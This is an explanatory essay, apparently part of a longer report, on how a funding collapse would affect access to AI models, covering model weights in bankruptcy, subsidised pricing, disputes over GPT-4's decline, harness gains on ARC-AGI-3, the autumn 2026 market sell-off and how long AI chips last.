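In a bankruptcy, a model's weights would be among the assets for sale, and the buyer would decide what to do with them. It might continue the service to keep existing customers, use the model only in its own products, or buy it for the staff and patents that came with it. A buyer can also want a company's technology without wanting its customers. In February 2025 the computer maker HP agreed to pay $116 million for much of Humane, a start-up that sold a wearable AI device called the AI Pin, and the devices lost their online functions ten days later. Humane had not gone through bankruptcy, but customers of a bankrupt company could lose a service in the same way.

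A bankrupt developer's model could also be published. When the Dutch company behind Blender, a 3D graphics program, closed in 2002, its investors agreed to release the code for €100,000. Supporters raised the money in seven weeks, and Blender is still widely used. A trustee could accept a similar offer for a language model, but would have a duty to creditors to get a good price. An exclusive sale would normally raise more, because publishing the weights ends their value as a secret. If the model was good at breaking into computer systems, the government might also object to publication or to a foreign buyer.

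A failed laboratory's models could be deleted through neglect. A bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that isn't worth the cost of keeping, and cloud companies eventually erase the data of customers who don't pay. The newest models would be in little danger because other companies would want them. Retired models are more exposed, because by the time a laboratory failed, free open-weight models might beat them on every test, and a bidder would see no reason to pay for them. Yet people like the #Keep4o campaigners have the least satisfactory substitutes for these older models. Their low price would at least make a rescue like Blender's more affordable.

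Ordinary customers would have little say in whether a closed model stayed available. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company that has licensed software or other intellectual property keep its rights when the owner goes bankrupt. But it does not oblige the owner to keep servers running, and most users of a closed model have paid only for access to a service, with no right to hold the weights. Microsoft is in a much better position because its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Other large customers could ask for escrow, which is common in business software. An independent agent holds a copy and hands it over if the supplier fails. To run a frontier model, the customer would also need a contract for the chips.

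### When the subsidy ends

Users can lose access to a model that is still on sale if its price rises beyond what they can afford. The risk depends on which costs the current price leaves out. If the price covers inference but not the training of the next model, a company that took over the service could charge the same and make money, as a host of Mistral Large 4 could. If the price does not cover inference, every question adds to the loss, and whoever runs the service has to raise the price or limit use.

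Some flat-rate plans have lost money. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. That July, when Anthropic announced weekly limits for its coding service, it said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its model. That figure was presumably based on list prices, so Anthropic's own cost would have been lower. Both examples concern heavy use, and light users of the same plans may well have been profitable.

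Suppose a student pays $20 a month and uses $60 worth of inference. When the subsidy ends, the student can pay three times as much, use a third as much, or move to a weaker model. The model has not changed, and a law firm may not notice the price increase. Averages of what AI can do would not show the student's loss.

A funding collapse would first affect people on free or discounted plans. From November 2025, OpenAI offered users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50. Investor-funded offers like this are easy to withdraw. Advertising could replace part of the subsidy, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT's cheaper plans in early 2026. Inference at a given level of ability has also become much cheaper each year, so people priced out of a model might be able to afford an equal one later. But falling prices have depended on new chips,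 better methods and competition between suppliers, and a funding collapse would weaken all three.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse

A service can also keep its name and price while the answers change. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told it to think step by step. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent. Many users had been complaining that ChatGPT was getting worse, and newspapers took the result as proof.

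Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program would have scored 100 per cent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". After trying numbers that were not prime, they concluded that neither version was really testing whether the numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered that they were, and the June version nearly always answered that they were not. They argued that OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, but that there was no evidence it had lost a capability.

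Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. The March version scored 84 per cent and the June version 51. Giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent, so the March version must have been doing more than guessing, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded. Telling the March version to think step by step raised its score by 24 points, but made almost no difference to the June version. This is good evidence of a real change, but only in how the model responded to one prompt.

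To show that a model has lost a capability, researchers have to try hard to restore it. They can reword the question, include worked examples, give the model more room to reason or fine-tune it. If the old score returns, the model could still do the task and only its default behavior had changed. If nothing works, a loss of capability becomes the more likely explanation, though an untried prompt might still work.

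In the same study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70 per cent of that version's answers passed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the change still broke software that ran the answers automatically. Users could fix this with a line or two of code, which would not have been possible if the model had lost its ability to program.

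Later tests showed that services can get worse even when the weights stay the same. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin at Stanford compared answers from companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. For 11 of the 31 services they tested, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. Possible causes include compression to save memory and faulty software.

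In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three separate bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users' complaints were partly right, and the company's routine tests had missed the damage. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of heavy demand, but outsiders can't verify this.

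Gao's team could detect the faulty Llama services because anyone can run the original weights and compare the answers. Only the maker has a closed model's original weights. Users can repeat a saved set of questions every week, but if the answers change, they usually can't tell whether the company altered the weights, the serving software or the hidden instructions sent with each request.

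## How much more a finished model can do: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A trained model can give much better results when the only change is to its harness, the program that gives it instructions, tools and memory. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Gaps like this are the main evidence that existing models have unused capability, which is the third claim in the argument that AI progress cannot be reversed. If they have a lot of it, people could get better results for years after a funding crash without paying to train a new model.

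### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems deal with unfamiliar problems. Each game is a small two-dimensional world with several levels, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, see what they do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. A language model receives each new screen as text.

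According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a model that needs far more actions to finish a level earns little. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but a typical person would not score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

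### Two harnesses and one model

A language model retains nothing between requests, so before each move the harness must supply any information it needs about the game so far. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, this harness condenses the earlier part.

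OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness kept Sol's past moves and brief notes but discarded the reasoning behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on its Semi-Private games show the same pattern.

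| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

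The two famous scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Changing the harness raised the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and by 45 at the high setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

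Besides getting better results, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting. Astra's weights and the games were the same throughout, and the Provider Adapter did not let the model write and run its own programs. ARC Prize tested that ability separately with a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict where the guards in one game would move.

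### Whether the capability was really unused

OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and it says that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already kept that reasoning and compacted long conversations. People using those products therefore had this advantage before ARC Prize ran its test. For them, the 37-point gap is how far the Standard harness understated Astra's performance, and there was little more to gain. Developers who called the model through a simpler harness could get better results by changing the harness, but this was a one-time gain.

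ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. The harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI should manage with its own notes. Comparing the two kinds of score without labelling them is misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for Sol without saying that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

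A fairer comparison suggests that a new model mattered more than a better harness. With OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, well below Astra's score in the Standard harness. Astra was tested on different games, but the comparison probably favours Sol because the public games seem to be easier. Without those settings, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on them, compared with its official score of 7.8 per cent. If OpenAI had stopped training after Sol, users could have roughly tripled its score on the public games, but it would still have been far below Astra's.

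### Sixty-eight open problems

Another way to get more from a finished model is to spend more on inference. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and more than half of those on the main list are still open. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who keeps that list, chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

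Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

The extra money bought even less than these totals suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they had metered the official run at too low a price, so each failed attempt actually cost about $550 and the whole run around $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, which they left out of the score because it had cost $405. On those figures, further attempts costing about $180,000 solved only two more problems, or about $90,000 each.

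The two successful attempts cost $363 and $617. Nearly all the rest of the money went on failures, because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. It failed on 56 of the other problems in 172 attempts. Even so, $90,000 is roughly what it costs to employ a junior mathematician for a year, and Bloom had picked problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Astra also had to write every proof in Lean, which makes the task harder than ordinary mathematics, so it may have found arguments it could not formalise.

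A harness with more features does not always help either. Epoch's agent could hand work to copies of itself, keep a lasting memory and search 476,000 mathematics papers. On a related set of open conjectures, using copies and searching papers had made no difference compared with a basic agent.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and outsiders can't tell how much of that success came from a better model and how much from heavier spending.

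### Putting the gains on one scale

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for improvements as different as points in a puzzle game and solved problems in mathematics. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, measures how many times more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new technique. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model of the same family would need computation C′ to reach that score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

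One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers trained further to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, and the further training took about 10^19, or about a tenth of 1 per cent as many. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training had taken about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, roughly 20 times as many as Toolformer's original training.

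The same tools gave a gain of about 7 on question answering, where Toolformer beat a model smaller than GPT-3, and no significant gain on translation. The gain from tools therefore depends heavily on the task. The estimated gain of 20 may also be too high. The definition assumes that developers train the larger model as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, and researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per weight was best. A more efficiently trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less computation.

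| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Agent that searches through possible actions | more than 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | more than 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |

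Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. But Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and did not know how much the techniques would help when combined. When they repeated their estimate for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, they found smaller gains.

These figures are out of date, because developers have since built the best techniques into their models, which now reason step by step and use tools without being told to. Asking Astra to think step by step in 2026 could not produce a ninefold gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which includes gains after training in its estimate of how fast AI improves, warns that nearly all the techniques studied date from 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to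 project the gains forward, but describes its estimates as partly guesswork.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The largest later gain on this scale came from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much training to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. Perhaps half of the benefit came from o1's additional training and the rest from its longer reasoning, so this gain required changing the weights as well as using more inference.

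*Scale or Reason?* (2025) found something similar with much smaller models. After general-purpose training on worked reasoning, a model with 3 billion weights scored 55.4 on open-ended mathematics, compared with 53.7 for a model with 14 billion weights and ordinary fine-tuning.

The results for inference alone are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from the previous year far more tokens than usual. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test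 of expert knowledge.

On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to repair real software, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. On a medical test, allowing about 600 times the usual number of tokens also added only 0.3 points. These gains in points do not convert directly into training compute, but they show that finished models have almost no untapped ability left for some kinds of work, at least with the simple methods the researchers used.

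Newer models gained more from large inference budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the comparison, stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer models did. If a crash stopped progress, people would therefore gain more from extra inference with a recent model than with an older one.

Extra thinking also helps less as a model approaches its highest setting. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, measured the gain from each increase in a model's thinking budget. For GPT 5.4 Pro, the last increase would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to only 50.3 per cent. Moving from the low to the medium setting would raise an average model's chance on spatial tasks from 50 to about 60 per cent.

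### How large the reserve is

Some people on AI safety forums argue that the reserve is large and that almost everyone underestimates it. They say that nobody knew most of what GPT-3 could do when OpenAI released it in 2020, and that laboratories have since hurried from one model to the next without studying any of them thoroughly. They expect people to know much better in three years how to use today's models, so they consider our failure to think of examples now weak evidence that the reserve is small.

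An example from mathematics came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major open problems. One result was a proof that there are nonsofic groups, algebraic structures that finite arrangements cannot closely imitate. Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, noted that Sol and Fable had since proved this too in their ordinary chat windows. Both models were already on sale, and apparently nobody had asked them in the right way. But the people who did ask knew by then that an AI system could solve the problem, which saved them from trying hundreds of others.

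Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the abilities that are easy to reach, and that the amount of untapped ability has probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. They accept that running current models with much more inference compute could give them the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but say this would cost too much for most purposes.

That estimate is plausible. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), ten times as much inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the best models improve each year as much as they would from more than 30 times as much training compute, including the effect of better methods. If both figures hold, tenfold inference equals four to eight months of progress, and matching a full year would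 take 30 to 900 times as much inference per answer. The comparison between inference and training compute is based on work from 2021 and 2023, and McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that on some tasks no amount of extra inference would match a year of progress.

A useful test is whether last year's best model, used as well as possible, can match today's best. Sol could match Astra on nonsofic groups, but not on ARC-AGI-3, even with improved settings. Sceptics also mention failures that look like a lack of ability, such as a model failing to find a difficult bug in a program it has never seen. Better prompts would probably help little in such cases.

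### Four years of work on one model

A bolder claim is that today's best models might be able to automate 95 per cent of current AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years with a tenth of the computation used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The argument is mainly that nobody can rule this out, because laboratories replace their models every few months and nobody has spent years finding out what a single one can do. The last models studied for that long were probably ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018.

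BERT's history, however, suggests that years of work on a finished model do not by themselves turn it into a different kind of system. Thousands of researchers adapted BERT to search, translation, document sorting and many other jobs, making it far more useful than it had been on release. But it never came close to GPT-4's abilities, which required new and much larger models. Modern models start with far broader abilities, so the same limit may not apply to them.

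*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) also gives some direct evidence about automated research. It studied AI agents whose job was to improve other models by further training. More tokens helped with easier targets, but on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, about 14 million more tokens gained only one extra problem, which could have been chance. The agents kept refining their initial strategy and did not find a better one. This does not refute the four-year claim, because a human team could suggest better strategies, but it suggests that people would have to do much of the research that the models were supposed to automate.

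### Whether ordinary work would benefit

ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not capture the complexity of the real world. The Erdős problems are hard, but a computer can immediately check whether a proof is correct and reject it if it isn't, so a model can try hundreds of times at little risk.

Most office work has no such checker. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. Even the 9 points overstate what a user would gain, because the researchers gave credit if any answer was correct, while a user with a dozen different answers would have to choose one. On medical questions, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

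But companies have worked much harder on harnesses for programming than for other jobs, so better harnesses may improve performance more in those other jobs. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in 2025, the model made many poor decisions. Anthropic thought more careful prompts and easier business tools would fix many of them. That may be right, but Anthropic sells the model, and each business would need somebody to write the prompts and connect the tools.

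### Paying for it in a slump

Some unused capability costs almost nothing to reach. The Provider Adapter saved money on every ARC-AGI-3 run, and a firm short of cash would have even more reason to adopt a change like that. Anyone running an open-weight model could do the same, since they can keep its reasoning text. But companies make cheap improvements first, so most of them would probably already be in use before a crash.

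Using more compute to run a model is harder to afford when money is scarce. A research institute might pay $90,000 for the solution to a famous problem, but a business that spends $1 on a routine task will not spend $30 or $900 to get the quality of next year's models early.

Long projects would need a sponsor too. If Fithian's estimate of Astra's training is right, a tenth of that computation would take at least 10,000 chips running for four to six months. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $150 million to $220 million, plus four years of salaries. A rich company or a government could afford this, and it would be much cheaper than training a successor. But if the model is closed, only its maker could give outsiders the access to the weights they would need.

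A slump would also remove the main reason laboratories neglect their finished models, which is that a year of work on the current model brings little benefit when a better one is due in a few months. If no successor were coming, that work would become one of the most useful projects left for anyone who still had the engineers to do it.

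## What fell in the AI sell-off of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of what happens when money for AI becomes scarcer. Between 6 October and 20 November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, lost about $8.7 trillion in market value, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. Some companies that borrow to buy AI chips also faced much higher interest rates. But by 4 December there was little sign that a shortage of money had led the largest companies to buy fewer chips or laboratories to train fewer models.

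### Two months of falling shares

The Nasdaq reached its record on 6 October. Two days later AI shares dropped on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's multiplied by twelve) was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). The following week investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, which buys AI chips with borrowed money and rents them out. On 30 October the Nasdaq fell another 2.9 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026), blamed that fall on technology companies' huge spending and a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel.

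Investors had another reason to worry after the midterm elections on 3 November, when several candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.52 per cent, its biggest drop in 19 months. Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) lists a loss of 9 per cent for Nvidia and more than 17 per cent for AMD and Micron, which also make AI chips.

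The Nasdaq fell about 10 per cent in the five days to Friday 20 November, the worst week of the sell-off, according to CadNews' *Wall Street Review* (2026). That Friday alone, Broadcom fell 12.1 per cent, AMD 13.3, Nvidia 13.8 and Micron 13.9 (WLRN, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026).

Some of these losses had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left during a scandal earlier in November, and the company's shares had since fallen by more than a quarter. They rose 31 per cent in a day when Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. A share that falls 25 per cent and then rises 31 per cent ends 2 per cent below where it began. The recovery in AI shares lasted until 4 December, when they fell again on news that OpenAI's revenue had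 stopped growing.

### What cheaper shares cost the laboratories

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. The shares closed at $97.17 that day but had fallen to $81.91 by the close on 24 November, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* puts the gross proceeds at $93.5 billion, more than any earlier flotation. The later fall reduced the value of investors' shares but not the cash Anthropic had already raised.

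A lower share price matters if Anthropic wants to sell more shares. To raise the same sum at $81.91 as at $97.17, it would have to issue about 19 per cent more shares, so its existing owners would give up more of the company. But the market still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 40 times its sales over the previous year. At that value, selling 1 per cent of the company would bring in about $15 billion.

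The change has affected OpenAI more directly because it is still raising money privately. It was seeking $20 billion in early December, after planning to raise at least $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, about 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that revenue was about the same in September, and that OpenAI claims to have more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Some of that may be assets it can't easily spend, but if most of it is cash, OpenAI could probably pay for its current training plans for some time without raising more.

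### Lenders and the price of risk

CoreWeave's bonds show how far confidence in the weaker borrowers fell. A bond pays fixed interest, so its yield, the return a new buyer earns, rises when its price falls. Bonds that CoreWeave issued in June at a yield of 9.675 per cent were yielding 15 per cent by mid-October, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. The yield on the company's 2031 bonds came close to 18 per cent on 4 December, according to the German article *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

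The higher yield shows roughly what CoreWeave would pay on new borrowing of the same kind, though the interest on bonds it has already sold doesn't change. Refinancing $10 billion of debt at 18 per cent instead of 9.75 would add $825 million a year in interest, and the company's interest bill already exceeds its operating profit. KSL's *Private credit roundup* puts CoreWeave's total debt at about $50 billion. Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* quotes an analyst who expected the company to use up another $80 billion of cash over three and a half years, so it can't carry out its plans without more borrowing.

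Yet CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply when it offered good security. In the same week that its bond yields came close to 18 per cent, lenders were eager to provide a $4.35 billion loan at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate. The loan pays for chips that CoreWeave will use to serve Meta, and the lenders can claim them if CoreWeave fails to repay. The lenders were relying far more on Meta's ability to pay than on CoreWeave's.

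A month earlier, on 9 November, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some lenders were reluctant to finance deals even when Anthropic or Google backed them. The evidence came from two unnamed sources, who did not identify the lenders. Nebius, which also rents out AI chips, had dropped plans in October for a risky bond but had obtained a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup.

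The biggest companies had much less difficulty borrowing. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion from 29 October into November, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. During 2026 the extra interest that investors demanded on ten-year bonds from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rose by about half a percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for sound industrial companies outside AI. The difference is about $3 million a year for every billion borrowed, which is too little to stop Amazon from building a data centre.

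### Spending plans

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, planned to spend up to a combined $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that only Microsoft was covering its own spending from its operations in the third quarter. With Oracle in place of SpaceX, the group spent $230.4 billion in its latest quarter, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. This was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, so they had to use savings or raise money.

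Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the cut to delays at the smaller cloud companies that supply it with computing power, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Microsoft had the money but couldn't spend it as fast as planned. No large buyer appears to have announced a cut for lack of money by 4 December.

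In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. PYMNTS found no plans to reduce AI budgets among 180 technology executives at large American companies, but it surveyed them between May and July, before the sell-off.

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI servers by 28 per cent for 2028 and 40 per cent for 2030, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*. Spending could still grow under the new forecast. For example, if SemiAnalysis had previously expected spending to double by 2028, it would now expect a rise of 44 per cent.

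Companies that rent out chips reported no shortage of customers. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, described customers lined up for years while analysts were trimming their forecasts. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reported Amazon's chief executive as saying that its cloud business had largely sold its 2027 capacity and a good part of 2028's. Both claims come from sellers, and the contracts are valuable only if the customers can pay.

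Nebius is a better example of how a smaller company might cope. It expects to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. According to MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Maps Out Financing for $45 Billion AI Buildout*, the company hopes to get $17 billion to $20 billion of this from customers who pay in advance and another $10 billion to $15 billion from secured loans. That leaves between $5 billion and $18 billion to raise elsewhere. If lenders stay cautious, Nebius will probably build less, and its large customers will have to wait or build for themselves.

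### Chips already bought keep running

Even a real cut in spending would take a while to reduce the computing power in use. This year's spending mostly adds new chips to the ones companies bought earlier, and those older chips keep working even if the budget is cut.

Suppose total installed compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. A year ago it was 1/*g* of today's total, so the share that is less than a year old is 1 − 1/*g*, if we ignore chips that have failed or been retired. At *g* = 2.5, this share is 60 per cent. Another 24 per cent is between one and two years old, about 10 per cent is between two and three, and 6 per cent is older.

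Measured growth has been close to this rate. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. About a year later it estimated that the computing power of all the main makers' AI chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The share of computing power under a year old would be 57 per cent at the lower rate and 70 per cent at the higher one. Most of the world's AI hardware is therefore new enough to have years of use left in a crash.

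Estimates of how many years AI chips stay useful differ. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years when the chips were useful for only two or three. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that customers were still renting all of its A100 chips, a design from 2020. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, and CoreWeave depends on lenders believing that old chips keep their value. Large technology companies also disagree. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

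Much of this disagreement is about when a chip is no longer worth keeping. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity, so an owner who is short of power or space may replace an old chip that still works. CNA reports that investors also feared chips would become obsolete before the data centres built for them could open.

If nobody buys new chips, that pressure mostly disappears. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about ten cents an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Karpathy rented H100s for $3 an hour each. If that price fell by 90%, to 30 cents, the rent would still be about three times the cost of electricity, though the owner would also have to pay for staff, repairs and the building. A working life of two or three years is therefore most plausible in a boom, when better chips keep arriving.

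Chips still fail either way. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta ran 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had roughly 200 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, 8 or 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault in a year. Many of the faults were probably repairable, so fewer chips should be lost permanently, but older chips may fail more often than Meta's new ones did.

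### Three years without new chips

The table shows how much of today's compute would remain if all purchases stopped, assuming that compute grew 2.5-fold a year before the stop and that 9 per cent fails each year afterwards.

| When owners retire working chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| At five years old | 89% | 78% | 63% |
| At three years old | 76% | 50% | 0% |

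If owners used each chip until it failed, about three-quarters of the compute would remain after three years. That would be only about a twentieth of what three more years of growth would have produced, which is a much greater problem for training new models than for running existing ones. Doctorow's lifetime of two to three years would leave no compute after three years, but only if owners kept scrapping working chips they could not replace.

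A complete stop is also unlikely. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the past year's purchases make up 60 per cent of current compute. If 9 per cent of current compute fails over the next year, companies could cut their purchases by 85 per cent and still replace it. If they halved their purchases, installed compute would still grow by about a fifth in the first year.

These averages don't show differences between owners. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its secured lenders could claim many of the chips and would have good reason to keep renting them out. But a laboratory that depended on CoreWeave might lose most of its share to a customer who could pay more, even if total compute stayed the same.

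### The fibre left by the telecom bust

The fibre-optic cables that Diehl and Doctorow have in mind date from the late 1990s, when telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre than anyone needed. By most estimates, they were using only a few per cent of it when the bust came in 2001. Their investment in the United States roughly halved within about three years, and several of the largest went bankrupt. A Singaporean company bought a majority stake in Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, for $250 million, and the cables went on carrying traffic.

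The comparison holds for ownership. The buyer who took over the network in bankruptcy paid much less for it than the previous owner had, so it could charge less. A buyer of CoreWeave's chips could do the same.

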